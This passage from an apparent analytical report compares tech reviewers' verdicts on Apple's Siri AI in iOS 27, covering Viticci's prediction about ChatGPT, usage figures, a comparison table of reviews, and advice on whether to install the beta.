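Velasco uses "absolute redemption arc" in Tom's Guide to describe iOS 27 as a whole. He and his colleagues had felt that iOS 26 left Apple behind in AI, and his praise for iOS 27 also covers faster app launches, photo editing and loyalty cards in the Wallet app. He writes that Siri AI "still has some catching up to do", and Smith says almost the same. Yet Velasco concludes that Apple is "no longer just playing catch-up" in AI. His two remarks are consistent only if the second is about features like Reframe, which he considered unlike any other AI photo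 tool he had seen on a phone.

Wong was the most enthusiastic about the assistant itself. After a month he couldn't imagine using his phone without it, and whenever he picked up his personal iPhone, which still had iOS 26, he felt "knocked back to the stone age". But he wrote in Gizmodo that Siri AI only "mostly" succeeds, and he doubted it would ever change everything in one big moment. He liked being spared taps and searches through an inbox he finds stressful, a benefit that Smith also described and called plain.

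Christoffel published his review on 23 July. He had wanted Siri to have general knowledge, hold a conversation and offer the same abilities on every Apple device, which had varied by device with the old Siri. He found that Siri AI met all three wishes, although the Apple TV and HomePod versions were still to come.

He says in his headline that the new Siri delivers "in every single way I'd hoped for", but he hadn't hoped for much help with operating apps or searching old mail. He praises its personalised assistance but gives no example. He guesses that his casual use of AI puts him "right in line with the average iPhone user". If he is right, his short list of hopes may predict public reaction better than a power user's longer one, but he offers no evidence that he is.

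Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* calls Siri AI "a clear step up", mainly because it follows a conversation. The reviewer thought Apple was most of the way there, and closer than expected. The site's separate review of the beta put Siri AI "roughly on par" with what Google had offered for some time.

Mayo answers Smith's disappointment most directly. In *The New Siri AI*, he argues that the new Siri is impressive because large language models are impressive, and that Apple has packaged "known quantities" in a well-integrated feature. He writes that none of it is cutting-edge, "but who cares". He and Smith agree about what Apple built and disagree only about whether a useful product also needs to be surprising.

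### Viticci's prediction about ChatGPT

After a month with the betas, Viticci thought Siri AI would probably be a massive success and a serious threat to OpenAI, but that it was probably not for him. In MacStories, he explains this with what he calls Apple's "trickle-up strategy", in which Apple starts with a simple product for the general public, then refines and extends it until it also suits power users.

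He concedes that Apple's models are far behind the leading ones, but he thinks Siri AI is intelligent enough for most people's requests, which are routine. It can also handle them across the whole iPhone, while Claude and ChatGPT are largely confined to their own apps. OpenAI and Anthropic don't control an operating system, so they can't let users open their assistants with a swipe from any screen.

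Viticci argued that the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying would have little reason to open it if Siri AI gave them a comparable answer with less effort and worked with the apps they already use. He suspected that OpenAI was turning towards business customers because it had anticipated this, but he presented no evidence for that motive.

The same simplicity is a disadvantage for power users. Viticci had reorganised his work around agents, which Siri AI couldn't replace, and he also wanted support for third-party apps. Users have only the controls Apple has built in, so they have few ways to fix something when it fails.

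Viticci's argument depends heavily on the word "comparable". He thought Apple's models were weaker than the one free ChatGPT users had, so his prediction holds only if those people mostly ask questions where the difference doesn't show. He has no data on what they ask. Many of them couldn't switch anyway, because Apple limits Siri AI to certain phones, languages and regions.

Viticci himself raises a further objection, which weakens his claim that good enough is sufficient. He thinks the technology industry underestimates "normal people", who may not care about coding agents but "can tell when an AI assistant is useful and when it's not". They will compare Siri AI with ChatGPT, and he feared they would find Apple's first version too little, too late. Someone who gets an unexplained error twice in a morning may decide that opening ChatGPT is less trouble.

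The market-research firm EMARKETER published a different view on the same day. In *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026), the analyst Gadjo Sevilla calls the new Siri "less of a takeover, but more like a fork in the road". He thinks Apple is building personalised features for its own customers rather than competing to offer a general-purpose model. If he's right, many people will ask Siri about their own messages and ChatGPT about most other things.

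### What the usage figures can show

No public survey or usage count seems to show whether people have moved from ChatGPT to Siri AI. Apple's best-known number comes from its event on 9 September, where Lilian Rincon, an Apple vice-president, said that users make more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day (Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple*, 2026). Apple released iOS 27 five days later, so nearly all of those requests must have gone to the old Siri.

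Apple mentioned the figure again during its November earnings discussion, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). The company also has more than 2.5 billion active devices, so the average is about one request per device per day. That gives Apple a lot of existing use to build on. But the total doesn't separate requests to set a kitchen timer from questions that people would previously have typed into ChatGPT, so it can't be used to test Viticci's prediction.

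ChatGPT's market share wouldn't settle the question either. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported in June that more consumers were choosing Gemini, although ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026) attributes the figure to the analytics company Sensor Tower. ChatGPT was already losing share before the public could try Siri AI, so a further fall in the autumn could simply continue that trend.

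Court documents provide more relevant evidence. Apple added ChatGPT to the old Siri in December 2024, and OpenAI hoped this would bring new users and paying subscribers. InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the results as far below expectations. TechRadar's *'Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage'* quotes a broader complaint in its headline.

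OpenAI had a reason to stress the low demand. It made these statements in a legal dispute with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which argued that the partnership held back competitors such as Grok. If hardly anyone used ChatGPT through Siri, the partnership can't have harmed those competitors much.

Even so, the episode shows that people won't necessarily use a chatbot just because it is available inside Siri. It may also support Viticci's point about convenience, because users had to give separate consent and go through several steps to turn the feature on. Siri AI answers by default, so the old integration can't show how people will respond without those steps.

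At least one person has made the kind of change Viticci expected. TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* describes giving Siri AI five jobs that normally went to ChatGPT's voice mode, and reports that Siri AI was changing how the writer used AI.

By November, investors were comparing Siri AI with a wave of personal agents from Meta and others that can shop and check bank statements on their own (Herrera, 2026, *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*). Asked about these agents, Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, said Siri was "primarily request-based today" but that its architecture allowed for much more. Gene Munster, an investor in Apple, called such agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem".

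In July, Viticci treated agents as tools for power users and chatbots as enough for everyone else. If ordinary people start using agents to shop, Siri AI will have to compete for those users on agent tasks, its weakest area.

### Old Siri, chatbots or agents

Much of the disagreement disappears once the reviewers' comparisons are separated. In the table, a blank means that the reviewer made no clear comparison.

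| Review | Compared with old Siri | Compared with chatbots | Compared with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | "smarter and faster" | closer, but with a lot to catch up on | |
| Tom's Guide | biggest upgrade since Siri began | | can't order food through DoorDash |
| Gizmodo | old Siri feels like "the stone age" | does the same searches without opening an app | |
| Christoffel | answers questions on far more subjects | | |
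| Techlicious | "a clear step up" | roughly level with Google | |
| *The New Siri AI* | "wipes the floor" with it | replaces them for everyday use | falls short of Claude and Codex |
| MacStories | "dramatically better" | more comfortable, but "very early" | not comparable |

All seven reviewers, including Viticci, preferred Siri AI to the old Siri. The three who wanted it to carry out longer jobs by itself found it lacking. The reviewers disagree substantially only about how it compares with chatbots, partly because they ask different kinds of questions.

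The split was visible as soon as Apple announced the assistant. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* pointed out in June that Apple's rivals had already moved on to agents. Federighi replied that it was "very early days" for long agent tasks. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought the delay didn't matter for consumers but would frustrate software developers. The July reactions of Christoffel and Viticci, who makes software himself, largely fit Wang's view.

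But the choice of comparison can't explain everything. Mayo calls the new Siri "reliably intelligent", whereas Viticci's biggest complaint is "the inconsistency of it all". An empty list of notes is a failure whether the user is used to old Siri or Codex. Wong and Viticci also got opposite results from personal context, and personal context disappointed Techlicious's reviewer, who was comparing Siri AI mainly with old Siri.

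The reviewers also differed in how forgiving they were when Siri AI got something partly right. Wong forgave an incomplete email draft, and Techlicious's reviewer trusted Siri AI more after it corrected a mistake. Viticci had more reason to be harsh about his overdue reminders, which Siri AI failed to correct.

So the headlines differ mostly because the reviewers compared Siri AI with different things. That explains much less of their disagreement about whether people could depend on it, where their experiences differed.

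### Whether to install the beta

Smith recommended the public beta to regular users of voice assistants and to people who had never managed to get their shortcuts working. He told them to back up their data first. The installation guide from 9to5Mac (2026) gives the same advice and warns of bugs, shorter battery life and trouble with third-party apps.

Techlicious was more cautious, even though its reviewer liked the new Siri. The reviewer advised most people to wait for the finished version and thought the beta suited only enthusiasts and people with a spare iPhone. This was mainly because of problems other than Siri AI's answers. Some app icons had vanished, the phone slowed down now and then, and the camera varied a lot in speed.

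Battery life suffered most. The Techlicious reviewer blamed Apple Intelligence features such as notification summaries, and suspected that the beta was also running extra processes in the background. But the reviewer had switched those features off in iOS 26, so some of the extra drain may come from using them at all, and that part would continue in the finished version. The review gives no battery measurements that could separate the effect of the features from that of the beta.

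Wong had a better experience. He thought the betas were stable enough to show what the final release would be like, although he recorded several crashes in the early versions. Velasco timed four apps on two iPhone 17 models, one running each system, and all four opened faster on iOS 27. Google Maps opened in 0.53 seconds instead of 0.88, while the Camera app opened only a hundredth of a second faster, too little to notice. Techlicious's reviewer felt that apps opened more slowly but did not treat this as a verdict, because a beta installed on a phone full of existing apps can behave erratically.

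Returning to iOS 26 from the beta meant connecting the phone to a computer and setting it up afresh. Techlicious advised making an archived backup before installing the beta, so that a later backup wouldn't automatically overwrite it. An older version of iOS generally can't restore a backup made by a newer one, so people without the archived copy could lose access to their saved data when they went back.

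Techlicious's advice to wait until September was the safest for someone with only one phone. Waiting meant two months without Siri AI, but a bad installation could have disrupted the apps they relied on every day.

### Viticci in September

When the finished version came out, Viticci called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air in the AI landscape". He now based his case on its integration into the device, its use of personal context and its links to apps, which he thought no other company could match.

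His complaints in July had included both personal context and third-party apps. By September he counted third-party apps as part of its strength, although many still lacked support. Apple's November preview for all developers addressed that gap. Siegler (2026), in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, thought the preview could be Apple's most important announcement of the autumn.

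Viticci also asked whether Siri AI was "passable" only because Apple has integrations that other companies' models can't use. If so, a stronger model with the same access would make a better assistant, and Siri AI's appeal depends on Apple keeping that access to itself. iPhone owners may not care where the convenience comes from, though.

By September, his opinion of Apple's models had barely changed, and he expected Siri AI to replace ChatGPT only for simple questions. In July, he had expected it to threaten ChatGPT's hold on free users. The two predictions are compatible only if simple questions make up a large part of what those users ask.
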